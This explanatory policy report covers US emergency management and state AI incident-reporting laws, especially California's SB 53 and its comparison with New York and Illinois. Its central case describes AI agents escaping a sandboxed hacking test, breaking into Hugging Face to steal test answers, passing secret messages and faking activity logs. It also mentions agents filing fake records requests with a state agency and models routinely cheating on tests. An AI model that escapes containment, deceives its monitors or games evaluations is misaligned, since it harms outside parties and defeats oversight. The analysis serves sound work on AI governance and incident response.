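# State emergency agencies and federal–state coordination in AI incidents

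## Who normally responds to an emergency in the United States, and what changes when AI causes it?

In the United States, local fire, police and ambulance services respond to an emergency first. If it is too large for them, they ask the state for help, and if it is too large for the state, the governor asks the federal government. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, or in which the system, its use or its theft causes harm. The country has no separate group of responders for such events, so the same local services and state offices handle them, using powers and routines that developed in response to floods, fires and storms.

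Emergency managers describe the arrangement as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported". *Course Overview*, a training text from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), sets the rule that an incident stays with the lowest level of government able to manage it. Most incidents never leave that level. *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026), a Congressional Research Service study, cites 28,469 incidents that state and local authorities managed in fiscal year 2025. Governors declared an emergency or disaster 439 times that year, and the president declared 61 major disasters.

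In almost all cases, a governor has to request federal aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023). The president then decides whether to make a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster aid. FEMA finds and coordinates what other federal agencies can offer, a role that the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) compares to a concierge's. States may soon do even more of the work. Bills in Congress and the May 2026 recommendations of President Trump's FEMA Review Council would both give them a larger share, though they differ on much else.

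### The state emergency office

Every state has an emergency management agency, but its place in government varies. Maryland puts it under the governor, Alaska under the general who heads the state's military department, and New Jersey under the state police. On an ordinary day, its staff assess hazards, write response plans, and train and run exercises with local responders. In some states, the agency also handles cybersecurity or issues public warnings.

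California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), for example, moves from monitoring to responding in stages, which *State Operations Center (SOC)* labels by colour. At green, the normal state, a duty officer monitors events. Analysts can step up to an "Enhanced Watch" and gather information so that the operations centre already has it if it opens. The centre opens at yellow for a small or moderate disaster, with some posts staffed, and moves through orange to red, when a catastrophe requires every post. Cal OES is also the state's agent for obtaining federal resources through FEMA.

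The state emergency management office finds out what local responders lack and gets it from the state police, the public works department, another state or a private supplier. It does little of the physical work itself. A governor's declaration of emergency makes much of this support possible by releasing money and state personnel, allowing purchases without the usual procedures, and activating powers such as ordering evacuations. Its exact effects vary by state.

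A declaration also lets a state request help through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC), an agreement that Congress approved in 1996 and all 50 states have joined. The affected state asks for what it needs, other states make offers, and the two sides sign an agreement before anyone travels. The state that received help pays the costs afterwards. Stienstra and colleagues report that 541 such missions took 15,146 people to 24 states between January 2024 and May 2025. They included police officers, medical staff, search teams and hazardous-materials crews.

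Governors command their state's National Guard, a part-time military force, except when the president has called it into federal service. They can also lend Guard units to other states. The National Guard describes the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) as a legally binding agreement between governors that lets units help another state under state authority.

State emergency agencies are smaller than their duties suggest. The National Emergency Management Association (NEMA), which represents the state directors, counts 8,613 emergency management and homeland security positions across all the states, of which 1,245, or about one in seven, are vacant. The average agency has 168 positions, according to NEMA's *Key Insights* (2026). Wyoming has 22 employees and California has 1,878, so a plan that relies on having an AI specialist on the night shift might work in California but not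 in Wyoming.

### Police power and the supremacy of federal law

A governor's emergency orders rest on the police power, a state's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. States use it to order quarantines and evacuations, and the Supreme Court relied on it in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) to uphold compulsory smallpox vaccination. Counties and cities have only as much of this power as their state grants them, which is broad in some states and narrow in others. The federal government has no such general authority. It can act only under powers the Constitution lists, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people.

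Under Article VI of the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress can displace state rules on a subject it has power to regulate. This is called preemption. Congress's power over interstate commerce covers most of what an AI company does. But Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, as the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997). A state emergency office may depend largely on federal grants, but its head still answers to the governor.

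For AI, this leaves states with broad authority over people and property inside their borders but much less over a company or data centre outside them. A bipartisan council of governors described a similar division in principles that the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced on 22 November. Under the plan, as summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, Washington would handle national and international risks from AI development, and states would stay free to protect their residents. The plan is a negotiating position addressed to the incoming Congress and has not been tried in an emergency. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, went further in a September letter to Congress, arguing that states cannot deal with the risks alone.

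### Four kinds of AI incident

Researchers usually sort AI incidents by cause, but a duty officer starts with what is visible and whom to call. Sorted that way, AI incidents fall into four kinds.

When a developer loses control of a model, the developer is the most likely to notice. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that detection depends on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Other people encounter the incident when they are its targets. In 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in October Anthropic disclosed that some of its agents had acted on government websites without instructions to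 do so. In one case, according to StateScoop's *Virginia governor orders statewide plan to address AI cyberattacks* (2026), they filed fake freedom-of-information requests with Virginia's Department of Education. Such a request looks like any other to the clerk who opens it.

The developer can stop a model that runs on its own machines. If the model has copied itself elsewhere, whoever owns that equipment has the means to stop it there. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists what an escaped system would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, electric power, factories and robots. Containment in this scheme means denying the system these resources, at worst by shutting down power. The scheme is meant for catastrophes in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Virginia episode was far less serious, and Spanberger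 said the state understood that no sensitive information had been accessed. States have so far faced mild incidents, and a plan written only for catastrophes would not help the clerk in such a case.

Misuse is different because it causes a kind of emergency that responders already know. Somebody uses a model to help with an attack, and a hospital's computers lock up, or doctors see several patients with the same unusual infection. The victim's technicians or the local health department notice first. AI's role may emerge only later, from the developer's records of the attacker's account. The developer can close that account, but by then the malicious code is running or the disease is spreading, and network owners, cyber responders and health officials have to stop it. If the attacker runs a freely downloadable model on a private machine, the developer has no account to close.

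It is hard to say how likely such attacks are. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, got four major chatbots to generate plans for mass-casualty and power-grid attacks, according to an article on the fire-service site FireRescue1 (Carey, 2026, *GAO*). An attacker with a written plan would still have most of the work to do, but such plans give fire and ambulance services a reason to train for better-prepared attackers.

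An AI system can also fail inside a public service that relies on it. Suppose a county uses AI to rank emergency calls and the system starts putting cardiac arrests last. A dispatcher, or a caller whose ambulance doesn't come, will be the first to notice. The county can go back to ranking calls by hand if it has kept the staff and paper procedures, but only the supplier can repair the system. Repairs can take a long time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which had nothing to do with AI, crashed millions of Windows computers and knocked out 911 services in several states. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in about 80 minutes, but technicians had to restore many of the machines one at a time.

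Failures caused by AI will be hard to distinguish from other breakdowns. Quinlan (2026) reported in *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* that experts advise state and local governments to treat outages as a "new normal" now that AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws. During the first hour of an outage, an officer may be unable to tell an AI fault from an attack or an ordinary bug.

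Fakes cause harm by drawing responders to emergencies that do not exist or by obscuring real ones. In May 2023 a fabricated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media, and the fire department of Arlington County, Virginia, had to announce that nothing had happened. Call-takers and press officers are the first to notice in these cases. No single organization can stop a fake on its own. Platforms can take down copies, telephone companies can block numbers, and the maker of the AI tool can bar the user if it can identify them. The state emergency office can use its warning system and its credibility to help the public, but a fire crew still has to go and check.

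### What a flood or a fire does not prepare responders for

Disaster response is organised by place. FEMA divides the country into ten regions and recommends certain kinds of aid county by county, and mutual aid sends crews from unharmed places to damaged ones. An AI system may belong to a company in one state, run on servers in another and do harm in all fifty at once. States could then spare little help for one another, and it might be unclear which government was responsible for responding. The president made declarations for the COVID-19 pandemic even though it had no single location. But COVID patients could be counted in each county's hospitals, while an AI agent that steals passwords or corrupts records may leave no physical damage in any county for an assessor to document.

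In an AI incident, a company also controls the evidence and the ability to shut the system down. Chemical plants are privately owned too, but since 1986 federal law has required owners of hazardous chemicals to file inventories with the state and the local fire department, so arriving crews can know what is inside. For AI, according to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergency planning, no US agency can verify where the most powerful chips are or what is running on them. The group adds that reporting an incident, which California now requires of the largest developers, is not the same as responding to it. The developer has the model's logs and the staff who can read them. Borrowing those staff through mutual aid would be awkward, because the National Emergency Management Association (NEMA) counts only 27 states with authority to send private-sector or other non-governmental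 resources through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC).

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) assessed what governments would have to be able to do in a set of crisis scenarios, and whether they could do it in time. Existing institutions could supply part of the response to cyber and biological attacks at short notice, but they mostly could not do so for loss of control of an AI system. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitute for any of them. The paper presents these numbers as tentative, and its pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, had at most two people rate each one, and looked at national governments rather than states. The pattern is still what one would expect, since states have health departments and cyber teams but no office whose job is to find a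 runaway model.

Time is the other difficulty. After a storm, state and federal officials may spend weeks on a joint damage assessment, and a governor generally has thirty days to request a major disaster declaration. Those periods suit damage that has stopped growing. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and for accidental ones he proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. River towns have long used flood stages to judge when high water is an emergency, but Somani and colleagues point out that no clear threshold exists for calling a loss of control an emergency. They add that containment may fail if a system has gained significant resources before anyone detects it.

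States can act faster under their own laws than through the federal request process. Local responders can start work without a declaration, and every governor can declare an emergency before the harm occurs, as governors do when a hurricane is offshore. A public weather service warns them of hurricanes, but a warning about a runaway model would have to come from its developer. Governor Spanberger's October 2026 order directs Virginia officials to hold regular briefings with AI companies, researchers and regulators, which may produce such a warning if the companies choose to give one. California law requires companies to give that warning.

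## What must AI developers report to California's emergency office, and did the rule work in 2026?

California's reporting rule is part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that train the most powerful AI models must report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES, usually within 15 days. The rule's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Cal OES concluded that the law did not require a report, and the public learned of the attack because both companies chose to publish what they knew.

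### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was the second attempt by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, to regulate these companies. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required them to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo a yearly outside audit, and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

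Newsom then convened researchers to work out an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), outlined an approach later called "trust but verify", in which companies decide how to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check it. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law.

The Legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the amendments and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendments removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large company from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would send Cal OES confidential summaries of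 their risk assessments for models used only internally, instead of having to publish the assessments. The amendment that mattered most in 2026 limited certain categories of critical safety incident to events that had caused harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The industry was divided, with Anthropic supporting the bill and several trade associations opposing it or asking for more changes.

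### Which developers and which incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the duty to report on "frontier developers". A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. The statute encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

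Much of the law depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
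- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

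A critical safety incident is any one of four things:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

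In the first three categories, a developer must report only after someone is hurt or property damage is enormous. If its most powerful model is stolen, it does not have to tell Cal OES until the theft leads to an injury. Only the fourth category can require a report before any harm occurs. The act's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, which also counts a theft of weights that leads to property damage, but that definition only determines which employees the chapter protects.

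### What the state receives

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must notify an authority appropriate to the incident within 24 hours, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. A developer could probably comply by calling the FBI, and Cal OES might then hear of the emergency second-hand or two weeks later. The 24-hour duty also applies only to events that already fit one of the four categories, which may not yet cover an out-of-control model that is about to hurt someone for the first time.

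The report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the event was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. Cal OES must review the reports and can share them with the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The statute gives Cal OES no power to demand more details or inspect a company's records. Cal OES may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state rule if the federal rule is at least as strict.

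Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are the state's only regular source of information about models that the public cannot yet use, and Cal OES must limit access to staff who need to know.

Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, outsiders have no official way to find out how many reports have arrived.

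A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The same penalty applies if the company fails to follow its own published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

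The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES's homeland security division, runs the online portal for these documents. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, both developers and the public can use it. So a company whose systems an AI agent has attacked could file a report itself, although Cal OES is not required to review it.

The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed only two positions and $618,000 a year for this work, out of 1,914 positions at Cal OES, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). It also proposed three positions to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations and two to write a guide to cooperation on AI and cybersecurity. The state's Department of Justice would get eight positions for its own work under SB 53. The subcommittee's staff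 recommended leaving all these items open at its March meeting. They also noted that the cost estimates made while SB 53 was before the Legislature had left out Cal OES because of late amendments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had confined the agents to an isolated environment without internet access and told them to hack, but only inside the test. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents were using inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 joined the attack. They carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED.

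Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. It published an account on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. Nobody was physically injured. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, later told lawmakers that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

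OpenAI had seen signs of trouble earlier. The first relevant activity dates to 8 May, according to *OpenAI* (Otto, 2026), a CyberScoop article about the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. An internal team noticed the message board in May and cut off internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged new activity, but OpenAI let the run continue until a service failed on 4 July. It resumed its evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

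### Did the attack meet the legal test?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI compared the attack with the four categories within days of OpenAI's announcement. They found in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that three did not apply and that the other was doubtful.

The first category requires a report only if someone tampered with or stole a frontier model's weights and a person was injured as a result. The agents used stolen credentials and were looking for test answers, and in any case nobody was hurt.

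The second category comes closer. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists both. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the harm to Hugging Face was far smaller.

The third legally requires a death or bodily injury as well as a loss of control. Most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its agents, but in August Lindsay declined to say whether the attack was a loss of control. He told lawmakers that the term has both technical and legal meanings and that OpenAI was still investigating.

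That leaves deception, which requires three conditions to all hold. The first is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to defeat its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might have just been using every means available, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. In late August, the research nonprofit METR published its own investigation, which found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. It is hard to see how faking logs would not count as deceiving the people monitoring the agents.

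The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exclude safety tests like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena read this exception more narrowly, which fits the wording better because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

The last condition, that the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But a risk can increase before anyone is hurt, and the best argument that this one did comes from OpenAI's own technical report, in which the company described the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security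 landscape".

A cautious company could have filed a report under the fourth category, especially once it knew about the faked logs, but it would also have had a reasonable legal defence for not filing. The developer decides first whether to report, and only it has the evidence. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident by 21 July, its report would have been due by 5 August.

### What Cal OES told lawmakers

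Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, who heads homeland security at Cal OES, told them that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say which category or condition he meant. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports. Snow answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but he gave no number of reports.

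By then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their AI systems had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Snow acknowledged that all these cases had come to light through voluntary statements. Since the incidents, his staff had briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and, seven months after the law took effect, were drawing up procedures for responding to a report of an extreme AI incident.

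Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, and that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. She described the reporting threshold as 50 people or a billion dollars, which slightly overstates it, because a loss of control that injures one person also requires a report. That makes little difference for cyberattacks, which seldom injure anyone directly. SB 53 would not require a report if an AI agent did $900 million of damage to California companies without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer.

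She also thought that what OpenAI had promised to publish would probably help the state more than a report under the law, and the four required items support her view. But voluntary disclosure also has limits. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate and limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem, which a regulator would want to know first.

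Anthropic discovered its own cases only when it searched about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's announcement. In three of them, its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. The duty to report would not have covered that model even if it had injured someone. Guru suggested that lawmakers reconsider the computing threshold.

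In September, a Cal OES spokesperson defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This defense makes sense for ordinary breaches, such as an employee giving a password to a fraudster, but it is weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, in which a company's own models attacked an outsider. By then, the METR and OpenAI reports had also shown that the company had seen warning signs for two months.

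Wiener, the law's author, seems to have changed his emphasis. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, although he did not consider the work finished. By September he said that the veto of SB 1047 had been a mistake and that the earlier bill would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy group that sponsored SB 53, argued that mandatory audits could already have been taking shape. Both men had campaigned for stricter rules, and nobody can know how companies would have behaved under a law that never took effect. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack, which he could do without a report to Cal OES.

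### OpenAI's proposal

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

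This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring anyone to prove deception or wait for an injury. It would probably miss much of what happened before, because in May and June the agents were mostly misusing OpenAI's own systems. A rule about harm to outside parties might not have applied until very late.

OpenAI also had something to gain, because it had already improved its controls after the attack. It said this had greatly hampered its research. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such requirements would burden smaller competitors and could protect established companies from them, but might still be necessary. The burden on small firms is easy to exaggerate, because few of them can afford to train a model with 10^26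 operations.

It was unclear whether the Legislature could make the changes in the last days of its session. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom gave that order in September. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out next steps towards mandatory standards.

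### How much should companies have to report?

Arnold and Llerena argue for a much lower threshold. If companies report only mass casualties or enormous losses, the government will learn little beyond what is already in the news. They object even more to the test for deception, because a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk of catastrophe has grown, without the investigation that a report is meant to start. They would at least require companies to report stolen models and losses of control before any harm occurs, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures.

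The argument is even stronger for an emergency office. Cal OES can send help after a disaster without a report from an AI company, because hospitals and local officials will call. But they cannot alert the office to a model that is out of control and has not yet hurt anyone.

Based on the dates in OpenAI's account, a lower reporting threshold might have given Cal OES an early warning. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem in May, so if the law had required a report whenever agents gained unauthorised access to the internet, the 15-day deadline would have expired by mid-June, weeks before the attack. A report on the alarm of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, which may have been too late to help Hugging Face. A lower threshold would therefore need a shorter deadline for at least some events. Even then, SB 53 would not have let Cal OES order OpenAI to stop its tests, but the office could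 have asked questions and warned companies that host AI models to watch for intruders.

The first argument for a high threshold is that AI models misbehave in tests all the time. METR had reported a few months earlier that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and Lindsay said that investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to go through billions of actions by agents. If every attempted escape were reportable, a pair of officials in Sacramento would spend their days reading about failed attempts and could easily miss a serious one. Each report would also take time from engineers who might still be containing the problem, and would leave the state holding sensitive details about how to attack AI companies.

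A broad duty could even discourage companies from looking for incidents. The 15 days run from discovery, so a company that never searches its logs may never have anything to report. Anthropic might have hesitated to review 141,000 logs if each finding had created a legal obligation. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger with risk assessments, which companies might skip or weaken if doing them triggers a duty to report. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring by law would similarly prevent companies from avoiding reports by not looking.

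Some of the other drawbacks are manageable. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice during an incident and a fuller account afterward, and that they report less serious events periodically and anonymously. They would also give officials the power to ask follow-up questions. Without that power, officials would receive more reports, but these would be four-line summaries that nobody could check.

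*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the sorting of incident reports as one of the choices California has to make early, because it will shape how the state manages these risks for years. It also says the state should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, one of the co-authors, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has studied the problem closely.

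Cal OES already sorts other kinds of warnings through its duty officer and its enhanced watch. A short notice that a company's agents had reached the internet without permission could go through the same steps. Most notices would need no action, and a few would justify a call to the company or to the federal government.

On balance, the case for a lower reporting threshold is stronger, provided it covers only a short list of events. Thefts of model weights, losses of control outside a test environment and break-ins to other organisations' systems are serious enough to report before anyone is injured. Public accounts up to early September 2026 describe only a handful of these events, few enough for two people to review. Nobody knows how many more the companies have not disclosed, but a large number would give the state more reason to collect reports. The objection about noise is much stronger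 against a rule that covers every failed escape or cheated test, and those could go into the quarterly summaries.

California has begun to reconsider the law. The Assembly's privacy committee scheduled an *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* for 27 October 2026. Leathley (2026) reported the next day, in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, that legislators had questioned AI executives and wanted broader rules. Newsom's office has said that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. But the act's yearly review, which the state's Department of Technology must first complete by 1 January 2027, covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department can recommend changes to who must report, but its review doesn't cover the four categories of incident, which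 New York and Illinois have copied into their own laws.

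## Where do the states' reporting rules conflict?

From 1 January 2027, a developer that must report a critical safety incident in California will usually also have to report it in New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define such an incident in the same words, so an event that qualifies in one qualifies in the others. The rules conflict over how quickly a company must report, which officials receive the report and whom those officials may tell.

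### Who receives the reports

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, originally had a broader definition that covered known or suspected events that caused critical harm or raised the risk of it, including failures of control. Companies would have reported these events to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's. She and Bores then agreed on a version that used much of California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026.

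This made it easier to comply with both laws, but it probably deprived New York of some early warnings. The original definition might have required a report on the attack on Hugging Face, which Cal OES found to be below California's threshold.

The final act also sends reports to a different agency. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* describes the recipient as an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has handled 72-hour cyber incident notices from those companies for years, so it has experience with such reports. But the RAISE Act gives the new office no emergency function. If an incident requires an evacuation or a public warning, the office has to pass the report to someone else.

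Illinois kept its emergency agency in the reporting process. Under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, reports go both to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS). Large frontier developers must also give IEMA-OHS the names of three contacts. Their fees cover the cost of administering the act, whereas the two positions proposed for Cal OES depended on the state budget.

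The table compares the reporting rules in Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York penalties in the table come from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving agency | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | IEMA-OHS and the attorney general |
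| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| What starts the main clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
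| Required content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description; the state's form must also cover internal use |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt, including copies sent to other governmental bodies | Exempt from the public records law |
| Who else may receive incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities, at the office's discretion | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
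| Who else may receive summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Nobody listed | Other governmental entities, at the office's discretion | Nobody listed |
| Maximum penalty (large frontier developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Reporting starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

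SB 53 does not say when a company has "discovered" an incident. An engineer may suspect one days before the legal department agrees that it qualifies, and the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the legal department agreed. Reasonable belief is a stricter test because it depends on the facts the company has, even if no one has yet concluded that an incident occurred. New York joins its two triggers with "or", which might let a company count from the later one. Illinois avoided that problem by using reasonable belief alone.

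### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, interferes with equipment in a hospital and injures a patient. The developer is based in California and has users in all three states. At noon on Monday 1 February 2027, it discovers what has happened.

The injury makes this a critical safety incident under all three laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer. An unreleased model would be a harder case, because New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A model that ran only inside a laboratory in California might not be covered.

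Nobody has to tell a state official about the incident on day 1. If the agent could still kill or seriously injure someone, the company has until noon on Tuesday 2 February to tell an appropriate authority, and the police in the hospital's city would probably count as one. None of the three laws requires the police to tell a state emergency office.

The New York and Illinois reports are due by noon on Thursday 4 February (day 4). They give New York's financial services office, IEMA-OHS and the Illinois attorney general the date of the event, a short account of it and the reason it qualifies. The New York office must then consider whether to tell the New York attorney general, and IEMA-OHS can alert the Illinois governor and the federal government.

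Cal OES, California's emergency office, may still not know about the incident, even though the developer is in its state. Illinois law lets officials send reports to "appropriate State agencies", which most naturally means Illinois agencies. New York's wording is broad enough to include Cal OES, so the official with the clearest authority to warn it works for a New York financial regulator and has no duty to do so. Confidentiality could be another obstacle. California exempts reports that companies submit under SB 53 from its records law, but Cal OES might need a different legal ground to keep a copy from New York confidential.

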